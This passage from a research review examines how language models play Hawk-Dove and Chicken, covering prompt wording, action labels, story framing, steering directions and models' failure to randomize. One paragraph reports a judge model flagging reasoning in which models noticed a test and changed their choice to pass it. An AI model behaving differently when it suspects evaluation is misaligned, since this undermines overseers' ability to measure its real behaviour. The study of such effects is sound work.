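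This is reasonable for simulating people, but it makes the results harder to interpret as a measurement of Llama's own behaviour. The final Hawk rates describe Llama with a particular prompt and a filter that discards some of its choices, and an agent built on the same model might have neither.

One of the revisions concerned aggression. In early trials, models often treated the games as competitions and defected to "beat" the other player, even in Harmony Games, where cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. By the earlier definition, that would be aggression. Cera Palatsi and colleagues then stated in the prompt that each player's prize depends only on their own points, and they kept such changes only if the problem went away.

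A change in wording could help, which suggests that the models had misunderstood the goal rather than that they were determined to win. A high Hawk rate in a prompt without such a statement might come from the same misunderstanding. The Harmony Game is a simple way to check. A model that defects there either isn't trying to maximize its own points or hasn't understood how to, so its Hawk rate in Snowdrift shouldn't be compared with V/C.

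### Models with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) also tested Snowdrift, but its prompts were far from bare. Every agent received one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and saw its opponent's type. The options were called COOPERATE and DEFECT. The agents played only against their neighbours in a network. In Snowdrift, as in the main experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents did better overall in regular networks than in random ones.

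In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average cooperation rate across such agents reveals little about the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, "thinking" types cooperated 22% of the time and "feeling" types 76%. The average was 49%, about the same as flipping a coin. An experimenter could move it anywhere between 22% and 76% by changing the proportion of each type.

The results also depend on the model. When Qiu gave the same personalities to a small Gemma model, the feeling types cooperated 58% of the time and the thinking types 2%. A Snowdrift average from a population like this reflects the mix of personalities and the model's stereotypes of them, so it shouldn't be compared with V/C as if it were the model's own Hawk rate.

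### What is missing from these designs

A reader needs the payoffs and the number of decisions to compare a Hawk rate with theory. The table includes the Chicken test by Kundu and colleagues (without similarity scores) for comparison.

| Study | Models | Payoffs (T, R, S, P) | Decisions | Hawk rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | 25 | Not given | About 70 per version for a frontier model | Below 9% for 20 models | Unknown |
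| *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* | 13 | Games with 2 to 10 actions | 12 to 30 plays per game | Joint score only | Differs by game |
| Mammadli and colleagues | 10 | Not given | 300 plays per pairing | 96% for Granite 4.1 8B, 0% for 3B and 30B | About 10%, inferred from scores |
| Cera Palatsi and colleagues | 3 | 11–15, 10, 6–9, 5 | 20 plays per game | Colour map only | 20% to 83% |
| Kundu and colleagues | 5 | 1, 0, −1, −10 | 10 replies per setting | 10% for most models | 10% |

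Only the last row gives both a known matrix and a rate to compare with it, but a model trained on text about Chicken may have already seen that matrix with its solution.

These designs are better for comparing models with each other. When several models face the same prompt, payoffs and opponents, a difference as large as the one between the Granite models is real, even if the baseline is unknown. But these designs can't show whether the difference comes from the models' preferences, their expectations or how they interpret the instructions.

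None of the studies in this section reports directly measuring what a model expects its opponent to do. The 38-game battery has produced 545,691 written explanations, many of which presumably mention such expectations. So far, the study has used them mainly to compare vocabulary and reasoning style between providers.

The other gap is that each experiment describes the game in one basic way, apart from changes in labels and their order. The 38-game study planned versions with cover stories and different goals but didn't run them at scale, so it can't show whether its models would still give way in Chicken if the prompt described the game as a border dispute.

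## Effects of game names, action labels and stories

People don't always play a border dispute the same way as a bare payoff table with the same payoffs, although game theory predicts that they will. Lorè and Heydari cite a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people chose differently depending on whether the experimenters presented a game as a Wall Street venture or a community effort. Lorè and Heydari's own study was an early attempt to separate the effects of payoffs and story in language models.

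Lorè and Heydari combined four games, including Snowdrift (another name for Hawk-Dove), with five settings: a summit between two countries, a meeting of chief executives, talks on environmental policy, a meeting of colleagues who both want promotion, and a conversation between friends. They gave each combination 300 times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which answered "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect). For GPT-3.5, each of the five settings predicted the choice better than any of the four games did. For GPT-4, the game usually mattered more, but the model always cooperated in the conversation between friends. In the other settings it played Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly defected.

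Lorè and Heydari found it worrying that the models were more hostile in Snowdrift than in the Stag Hunt, because Snowdrift has the structure of nuclear brinkmanship. But their Snowdrift payoffs penalise mutual defection so lightly that the equilibrium defection rate is 83%. Frequent defection in this game is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 would treat a real risk of catastrophe.

The friends setting also changed the model's goal as well as the wording. In the other settings, points stood for profit, geopolitical advantage or a promotion. In this one, the instruction was to pick whatever was best for the friendship, so a model that cooperated may simply have been following it. All five settings also had to fit all four games, so none of them could explain why, for example, mutual defection was worse than giving way. Later researchers wrote stories that explain such differences in payoff.

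### Chicken as a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,535 such stories, of which 379 are games of Chicken. It draws on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 selected 604 entries that involve several parties with their own interests, and matched each with the games it could plausibly become. It then wrote a scenario for each match, with an account of about 300 words from each side's point of view, a short label for each action and a set of payoffs between −10 and 10. The accounts describe the four outcomes in words and avoid the vocabulary of game theory. In the basic version of the test, the models are not given the numerical payoffs.

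Each entry fits three games on average, so the same risk can become either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken. In one published story, two countries decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The story is a Prisoner's Dilemma because the narrator would rather be in an arms race than be the only one to hold back. It would be Chicken if the arms race were the worst outcome.

GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios and kept 379 of its 386 Chicken stories. A program then checked the payoffs and found the right order in 378 of them. Two members of the research team sorted 30 scenarios into the six types of game from the text alone and agreed on 26. These checks are weaker than they look, because GPT-5.1 wrote the stories, graded them and was one of the models tested. The program checked the numbers but not the stories, and the human check included only five Chicken scenarios.

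Cobben and colleagues tested fifteen models. Each model read the two sides' accounts separately and advised the narrator of each, rather than acting for itself. The researchers then combined the model's two answers as if two copies of it had played each other.

A story that only ranks the outcomes doesn't determine an equilibrium Hawk rate. With the order T > R > S > P, that rate can be anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on how much worse a crash is than giving way. The Hawk rates observed in the stories can be compared with each other, but not with V/C.

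### Why the benchmark's score is not a Dove rate

The main score is "utilitarian accuracy", the share of scenarios in which the two choices produce the highest total payoff. In Chicken it ranges from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, with an average of 77%. Some outcomes in which only one side gave way also count as accurate, so the score doesn't measure how often both gave way.

Two Doves earn 2R in total, and a Hawk and a Dove earn T + S. In 33% of the benchmark's Chicken scenarios, these totals are equal, as in the standard Hawk-Dove game, and both outcomes count as correct. Mutual yielding is the only correct outcome in 61%, and in the remaining 6% the total is highest when exactly one player yields. A model that always chose Dove would therefore score 94%. A pair in which one player always chose Hawk and the other always chose Dove would never crash but would score only 39%.

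Two other scores in the paper allow a better estimate of the Hawk rate. They give the share of cases that ended in mutual yielding, which is the best outcome for the worse-off player, and the share that ended in a pure Nash equilibrium, where only one side yields. The remaining cases either ended in a crash or had no valid answer. The last column gives the range of Hawk rates that fits these shares, depending on how many of the remaining cases were crashes.

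| Model | Utilitarian accuracy | Both give way | One gives way | Crash or no valid answer | Implied Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 79% | 17% | 4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66% | 59% | 25% | 16% | 15–29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 40% | 39% | 21% | 25–41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% | 31% | 42% | 27–58% |
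| Average of all 15 | 77% | 77% | 13% | 10% | 7–17% |

Most of the points Claude Opus 4.5 loses come from cases where both sides give way and the total would have been higher if only one had. Scores also depend on payoff values that the models didn't see. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random without changing their order, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

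They also ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of scenarios from all six games. On average, 92% of the runs gave the most common outcome for their scenario, so a model's Hawk rate on the benchmark mostly reflects which stories lead it to play Hawk, rather than random choices within each story.

### The same games without the story

Cobben and colleagues also presented two other versions of the scenarios. One added the payoffs to the story, and the other showed only a matrix with the options "Action A" and "Action B".

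Adding the numbers lowered utilitarian accuracy by 10.6 percentage points and raised the share of pure equilibrium outcomes by 7.7 points. Both figures combine results from Chicken and a larger set of Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the drop in accuracy may come mainly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the numbers make it obvious that defecting always gives a higher payoff.

For the bare matrix, the paper reports Chicken separately. Average utilitarian accuracy rose by 2 points and the share of equilibrium outcomes fell by 3. The paper's general conclusion that most models come closer to Nash play without a story therefore doesn't hold for Chicken. (Even perfect equilibrium play would not produce a high share here. Two copies that mix independently at the same rate end up with one Hawk and one Dove at most half the time.)

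The small average change hides some very large ones:

| Model | Accuracy with story | Accuracy with bare matrix | One gives way, with story | One gives way, with bare matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 94% | 3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 92% | 39% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66% | 85% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 82% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 25% | 31% | 36% |
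| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 24% | 17% | 0% |

Eight of the 14 models changed by no more than 5 points on either measure. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 chose Dove almost every time in both versions. They played Hawk less often than equilibrium requires for any of the matrices, because the lowest possible baseline for Chicken with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10 is 1/19, or about 5%.

Grok 4.1 Fast is the clearest case of a story making a model more hawkish. It played Hawk in at least a quarter of its decisions when it read stories about companies and governments, but almost never when it saw only the payoff matrix. Testing it only on the matrix would have suggested that it nearly always backs down.

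Without the story, Llama 3.2 3B probably just kept picking the same letter, which made it look extremely reckless. In the benchmark's No Conflict games, where one option is best for both players, its score fell from 100% to zero. In the Coordination games, where any match counts, it rose to 100%. Always picking the same letter would produce both results, as well as many crashes in Chicken.

### Promises that led to crashes

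A prompt can also include information about what the other player will do, without changing the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt that they hoped would improve outcomes. In Chicken, they told the model in one version that the other side had sent a message saying it would give way. In another, they told it that the other side had signed a binding contract to do so, with penalties for breaking it.

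Adding messages or contracts backfired. Averaged over the six models in this part of the study, mutual crashes rose from 6% of Chicken scenarios to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Since both sides play Hawk in a crash, the Hawk rate with contracts must have been at least 38%.

Selfish players who believe the promise should respond this way. The contract led to more crashes than the message, which also fits this explanation because the contract gives a stronger assurance. The result doesn't show that the models became more aggressive.

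This result does not show that real contracts would cause crashes, because each player was told only that the other had promised to give way, not that it had made the same promise. When both went straight, they broke contracts they hadn't been told they had signed. A real agreement would state both parties' obligations. Telling the model what it should do worked much better. When a trusted mediator recommended an action, utilitarian accuracy across all six games rose by 31 points.

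### Recognizing a test and recognizing a game

A model might also give way because it suspects it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues used another language model as a judge to read the reasoning of ten models and flag cases in which a model noticed the test and changed its choice to pass it. The judge flagged 9 of 2,666 pieces of reasoning (0.34%), and 1 of 478 in Chicken. This gives no sign that the low Hawk rates are mostly due to models trying to pass a test, but the judge could read only summaries for half of the models, and a model could notice a test without writing it down.

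A model can also recognize the game without suspecting a test. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify which of the six games a scenario represented, Gemini 3 Flash was correct 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91%. Llama 3.2 3B was correct 11% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Recognizing a familiar game becomes a problem when a model repeats the textbook answer instead of working from the payoffs. Recognizing Chicken does no harm if the model then calculates the right mix of swerving and going straight. But a model that applies a learned rule such as "going straight is reckless" will swerve even when a crash is only slightly worse than giving way.

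Some experimenters disguise the game to try to keep AI agents from recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* leaves the game's name and any mention of prison out of its prompts and calls the actions blue and yellow. An experimenter has to remove these cues one at a time to find out which of them matters.

### What the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" do

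Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, whose prompt template is described in the first section. Two copies of each model played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds and answered with a single word. The original prompt named the game and stated that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each later version in the table removed or changed something else. The table shows the average share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

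| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game no longer named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated nearly all the time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but only about half the time or less when they were called Circle and Square. The incentives were the same, so the familiar words had been keeping cooperation high. Even with the neutral labels, the models didn't consistently follow the payoffs, which make defection the best choice in every version.

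Llama-3-8B was the only player that appeared rational in the original version, where it cooperated 3% of the time. Its cooperation rose to 51% when the prompt no longer named the game, and to 100% when the temperature was also set to zero. The payoffs were identical, so its earlier defection seems to have come from recognizing the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than from working out which move scored higher.

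Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 unfamiliar games with random payoffs and the action labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the usual temperature, none of the three larger models cooperated more than 39% of the time in any of these six games. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, but Llama-3-70B did so in none.

#### Inside the network

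They also looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next word. The logit lens converts the state after an earlier layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Up to layer 23, Defect had a higher probability than Cooperate. The probability of Cooperate then climbed to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the last layer. With Circle and Square, there was no such late rise.

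Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether they could control the model's choice. They compared its internal states on contrasting prompts and extracted a direction that separates them. They then held the state's position along this direction at a fixed value, in one layer and at the last word of the prompt. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the probability of Cooperate rose steadily from zero to about 93%, while the model's text stayed fluent. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice in this model. However, when they repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a quite different direction, and fixing the state's position along it had little effect.

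The lens explains the models' behaviour less well than the paper claims. For Llama-3-8B, the curve looks almost the same whether or not the prompt names the game, although removing the name raised its cooperation from near zero to half or more. The paper also argues that the last layer's correction predicts which models cooperate when they reason in writing. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of Cooperate, at 82%. But when it reasoned in writing, its results were at distance 0.00 from the equilibrium, which means both copies defected in practically every round. The paper's text describes this as full cooperation, which contradicts its definition of the distance. The evidence that labels affect the models' choices therefore comes mainly from the behaviour in the table above.

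#### From "Cooperate" to "Dove"

The study's four named games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies, so Chicken was not among them. Some of the 48 random games have two pure equilibria, as Chicken does, but they used only neutral labels. The claim that "Hawk" and "Dove" affect models similarly is therefore an inference. It is strongest for Snowdrift prompts that call the actions "cooperate" and "defect", since those labels had an effect in the study.

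The label "Dove" could make models choose that action more often, as "Cooperate" does, because the word stands for peace. But "Hawk" and "Dove" also name a textbook game, so they might lead a model to recall the V/C formula and play Hawk more often than it would with neutral labels. No experiment in this section compares these labels with neutral ones.

A direct test would use the same payoff matrix with several pairs of labels, such as Hawk and Dove, straight and swerve, and Circle and Square. It should also include a version with Hawk and Dove swapped, so that "Dove" names the action that risks a fight. A model would choose that action equally often in every version if it responded only to the payoffs, but more often after the swap if it tended to pick the word "Dove".

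Labels with strong associations don't always change models' behaviour. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied groups of models that share a limited resource, where one powerful member takes its share last. The prompts called this member the king and the others peasants. To test whether the models were acting out a familiar story, the researchers replaced these titles with "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the resource within about one round in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it for all 12 rounds in all five. However, these labels described the players, while "Cooperate" describes a choice and implies a judgement about it. Neither result establishes how the label "Hawk" would affect models' choices.

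### Tests for a recalled answer

*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes both Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift, argues that classic games don't cause a leak from training, because each is a whole class of games and behaviour can differ widely between instances. This reasonably addresses the worry that a model has memorized a particular matrix, but a model can also memorize an answer for a whole class. "Always defect" is correct in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Llama-3-8B's play changed when the game's name was removed, which suggests that it had memorized an answer of this kind.

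The argument works better for Hawk-Dove, because the correct mix of Hawk and Dove depends on the payoffs. But a model may have seen a common matrix, such as Kundu and colleagues' Chicken matrix, along with its solution. If a model gives the correct answer of 10% for that matrix, the following changes to the prompt would help show whether it calculated that answer or remembered it.

| Change to the prompt | New payoffs | Baseline Hawk rate | Hawk rate if the model calculates | Hawk rate if the model recalls "10%" |
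|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the actions Circle and Square | 1, 0, −1, −10 | 10% | 10% | 10% if it still recognizes the game |
| Double every payoff and add 1 | 3, 1, −1, −19 | 10% | 10% | 10% if it still recognizes the game |
| Make a crash less costly | 1, 0, −1, −5 | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Only the last change makes the two kinds of model give different answers even if both recognize the game. The first two changes are still useful, because a model that moves away from 10% must have been relying on something other than the incentives. This may be memory, but it may also be the size of the numbers. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* multiplied the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10, and found that cooperation depended on the stakes. It also ran the same games in English and Vietnamese, and the language sometimes made as much difference as the choice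 of model. Translating a prompt is therefore another way to check whether a Hawk rate depends on the prompt's wording.

### Whether to average over wordings

One way to handle these effects is to treat wording as noise. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* does this by labelling the actions with random letters and shuffling the options. This is the right method for testing whether the Hawk rate follows V/C, because a model's tendency to pick a particular letter is irrelevant to that question.

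Stories are different, because a deployed agent always meets a conflict in words, such as a message about a supplier that won't lower its price or another agent that wants the same server, rather than as a payoff matrix. If Grok 4.1 Fast plays Hawk much more often in stories than in matrices, an average of the two Hawk rates would describe neither. The difference between them is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave.

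But a model can respond differently to two stories because they describe different situations, not only because their wording differs. A story about a power grid includes people who would lose electricity in a crash, and the matrix gives them no payoff. A model that gives way for their sake is responding to stakes that the matrix leaves out. Stories can also change what the model expects of its opponent, as the promises did, or what it is supposed to achieve, as in Lorè and Heydari's conversation between friends. Calling all of these effects "framing" makes sensible responses look like errors.

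Experimenters can separate these influences by changing the payoffs within each story. For example, they could write ten stories about different conflicts, each with one version in which a clash between two Hawks is a setback and another in which it is a disaster. A model that always plays Hawk in both versions of a story about a price war, and never in either version of one about a power grid, is responding to the setting. A model that plays Hawk less often in the disaster version of every story is responding to the payoffs, even if some stories make it more hawkish than others. A single average over all the stories and versions could hide this difference, so experimenters need to report the Hawk rate for each version of each story.

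## Whether language models can randomize

To match a baseline of 40% Hawk, a model has to give different answers to the same prompt. It must work out that 40% is the right mix and then produce it, so that about 40 of 100 replies to the prompt are Hawk. In a series of games, its choices must also be independent, or an opponent may be able to predict the next one from the earlier ones. Experiments that test these abilities separately suggest that recent models can often work out the mix but rarely produce it without help.

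Nobody seems to have tested whether language models can randomize in the Hawk-Dove game itself, so most of the evidence comes from other games and from simple requests to choose at random.

### Choosing the mix

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The table gives the payoffs as multiples of a base prize.

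| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k for Row, 1 for Column | 1 for Row, 2 for Column |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1 for Row, 2 for Column | 2 for Row, 1 for Column |

The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal when p is 1/2, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. To make Row indifferent, Column should play Left with probability 1/k. As in Hawk-Dove with unequal prizes, a player's equilibrium rate depends on the other player's payoffs, so this game can be used to distinguish equilibrium play from a simple response to one's own prize.

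Three of the models were open-weight (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models made each decision in a new conversation. The prompt listed both players' earnings but didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing, or tell the model to maximize its earnings.

Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters as names for the actions, assigning the letters both ways and listing the options in both orders. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times, at base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. That gives 1,440 or 360 replies for each role and multiplier. These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering:

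| | Row plays Top, k = 4 | Row plays Top, k = 8 | Column plays Left, k = 4 | Column plays Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
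| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

At a multiplier of 8, every model chose the action that could win it the high prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People behaved similarly in the 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt that inspired the design, where 96% of the participants in this role chose the equivalent action, Top.

The models made this mistake even though they knew the theory. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model computed the equilibrium correctly and then justified choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

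This is more defensible than it looks. At a mixed equilibrium both actions earn the same on average, so making a single pure choice does not lower a player's expected payoff if the opponent plays the equilibrium mix. The prompt also asked for one letter and described a one-time decision. Top is the better choice against any Column player who chooses Left more than 1/k of the time, or only 12.5% at a multiplier of 8.

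Some guesses about the opponent were bad, though. As Row, Gemini mostly chose Top because it expected Column to play Left often enough. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and it always chose Right. Against a copy of itself at a multiplier of 8, Top would have earned it half as much as Bottom.

Gemma 4 and Haiku came fairly close to the equilibrium as Column, but the sampled replies don't show them trying to mix. Replies that chose Right usually cited its larger weight in the equilibrium, and those that chose Left broke the tie in favour of the players' joint earnings. The split between these two arguments roughly matched the equilibrium proportions. A Hawk rate near V/C could arise in the same way, without any attempt to randomize.

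A story can also distract a model from the equilibrium. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models that they were running a startup whose larger rival wanted to push it out of business. Both firms had to choose a luxury or an affordable product. The startup would earn $10 million if it alone chose luxury, $15 million if it alone chose affordable, and nothing if both chose the same. If the rival only wants to minimize the startup's earnings, the startup should choose luxury 60% of the time. The models instead tried to outguess the rival. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reasoned that the rival would choose affordable to block the $15 million payoff, so the startup should choose luxury. Such reasoning leads to a single action, and small details of the prompt can affect the step at which the model stops trying to outguess its rival.

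### Carrying out a stated probability

Foster's other task had no opponent or prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter the rest of the time. The task used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, and Haiku and Gemini each did so in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840. If they had followed the stated probabilities, the expected counts would have been about 166 for Luna and 666 for Nemotron.

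Such a model would always play Dove if told to play Hawk 40% of the time, and would always play Hawk if told to play it 60% of the time.

Yang and Zhang found the same jump at one-half in all eight models they tested. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45%, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. The model strongly favoured the word "sun" over "moon" at even odds, but it never chose "sun" when the requested probability of that word was 49%.

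Yang and Zhang also tested five models on a realistic problem. A fragment of genetic sequence matches two genes equally well, and earlier fragments have gone to the genes in a ratio of 1,000 to 1,500. To keep the final counts accurate, a program should assign such fragments to the first gene 40% of the time. All five models worked this out, but they almost never chose the first gene.

This habit makes equilibrium reasoning hard to detect in Hawk-Dove. A model that computes the equilibrium probability of Hawk, V/C, and then picks the likelier action plays Dove when V/C is below one-half and Hawk when it is above. A model that ignores equilibrium and assumes its opponent is equally likely to play either action makes the same choices. The two models agree for every payoff table in which T > R > S > P, because Hawk is the better reply to an even mix exactly when its equilibrium probability is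 above one-half. Researchers could distinguish them only by using unequal prizes or by reading the models' written reasoning.

#### Describing a mix and acting on it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was reading the instruction. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution of answers, it gave the correct 70% and 30%.

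*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* and Kundu and colleagues both asked models for probabilities in their Chicken experiments, so they tested only whether a model can describe a mixed strategy. Some models gave Kundu and colleagues the equilibrium answer, a 10% chance of playing Hawk. If the prompts had asked for a single action, these models might well have swerved every time, which is a Hawk rate of zero.

The temperature formula given earlier, 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)), shows why a higher temperature often doesn't help. For a 30% chance of Hawk, the difference between Dove's score and Hawk's, d, has to be about 0.85 times the temperature, τ. Jang and colleagues found differences of more than 14 on some of their tasks. With a difference of 14, a 30% chance would need a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o accepts a maximum of 2. At that setting, the model would give the less likely answer less than once in a thousand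 replies.

Where the difference in scores is smaller, temperature has some effect, though not always a useful one. In Foster's stated-probability task, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately. Raising it to 1.25 didn't reduce the error further. In the matching pennies game, higher temperatures moved the models' choices towards 50%, whatever the equilibrium was. Raising the temperature in a Hawk-Dove game with a baseline of 50% would therefore make the model appear more rational.

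Training seems to be partly responsible for how poorly models randomize. Jang and colleagues compared three base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. They measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions, which for two options is the difference between the requested and actual probability of either one. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In another model, OLMo 2, it rose at every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra training on code without instruction tuning didn't increase it. Rewarding a model for its single best answer may teach it to repeat that answer, but these comparisons cover only small models and don't isolate which part of the tuning increases the distance.

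#### Randomness from a string of characters

Language models can sometimes randomize when given a method for doing so. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their choice from it. To play Hawk 40% of the time, a model could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by five, and play Hawk if the remainder is 0 or 1.

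The characters don't need to be perfectly random. If each one has an odd code 60% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of five codes is odd about 50.02% of the time, because the biases largely cancel. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the error shrinks as the string gets longer, provided the characters aren't too biased.

On a task with two unequally likely options, the paper's prompt cut the gap between requested and actual frequencies, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, by 85% to 98% in five models. Without the prompt, GPT-4o's score exactly matched that of a model that always chose the likelier option in a 70/30 split.

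Other kinds of step-by-step reasoning didn't work in Jang and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to the model still having to come up with a random number, because its choice is biased. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Foster's models had a similar problem. About 65% of Gemma 4's replies in the stated-probability task mentioned the result of an imagined draw, yet Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter. A long string depends much less on any single biased choice.

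An experimenter measuring an agent's default behaviour shouldn't add the string instruction, because it would change that behaviour. The instruction could still show whether a Hawk rate of 0% comes from a preference for Dove or from a failure to carry out a mixed strategy.

### Independent choices over a sequence

Many Hawk-Dove experiments have repeated rounds and show the model its earlier choices. Foster tested the effect of seeing those choices by asking models for ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities.

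When the probabilities were equal, the record moved five of the six models to an overall share between 49% and 55%. They got there largely by alternating, switching from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent choices at even odds would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Independent choices would produce about 12 such sequences.

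With a stated probability of one-third, alternation no longer gives the right share, and Gemma 4 seemed to fill a quota instead. It chose the less likely letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent choices would again do so in about 12. It almost never chose that letter in the first decision, so a one-shot test would have shown almost no randomization. The commercial models and Nemotron still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

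Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. If the requested probability of "1" was 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave "0" as its first answer and "1" as its second. When they asked for ten answers with a 15% probability of "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1", although the number should vary from reply to reply.

In repeated Hawk-Dove, a model that plays exactly four Hawks in every ten rounds matches a 40% baseline. But if it has used all four by round seven, an opponent that has noticed the quota can predict that it will play Dove in the last three. A model that alternates between Hawk and Dove is even easier to predict.

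The number of Hawks in each sequence can show whether a model is filling a quota. With ten independent choices at 40%, the count has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a model that plays exactly four Hawks in every sequence isn't choosing independently. Frequent switching is harder to interpret, because two players may be taking turns. If they alternate out of step, one plays Hawk while the other plays Dove, and each averages 2 points when V = 4 and C = 10. If they alternate in step, they fight in half the rounds and average −0.5. Reports of repeated games therefore need to include how often each pair of choices occurred, as well as each player's Hawk rate.

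### Random-number tools

An agent that can use software doesn't have to produce its own randomness. Foster repeated both tasks with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The model could request up to four numbers and use them in any way.

In the stated-probability task, the models used the tool in nearly every decision. Their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, which is about what chance alone would produce with these sample sizes. They usually applied the obvious rule, such as playing Hawk when the tool's number was below 0.4 if the target Hawk rate was 40%.

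In the matching pennies game, where the prompt didn't state a mix, some models often didn't use the tool. The table shows tool use at multipliers of 4 and 8. The last two columns show how much an opponent could gain by learning the model's habits. Foster estimated this by finding the opponent's best action from half of the replies to each prompt and calculating what that action earned against the other half. The gains are averaged over all three multipliers and both roles, and are given as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

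| Model | Decisions in which it used the tool | Row plays Top at k = 8, with the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
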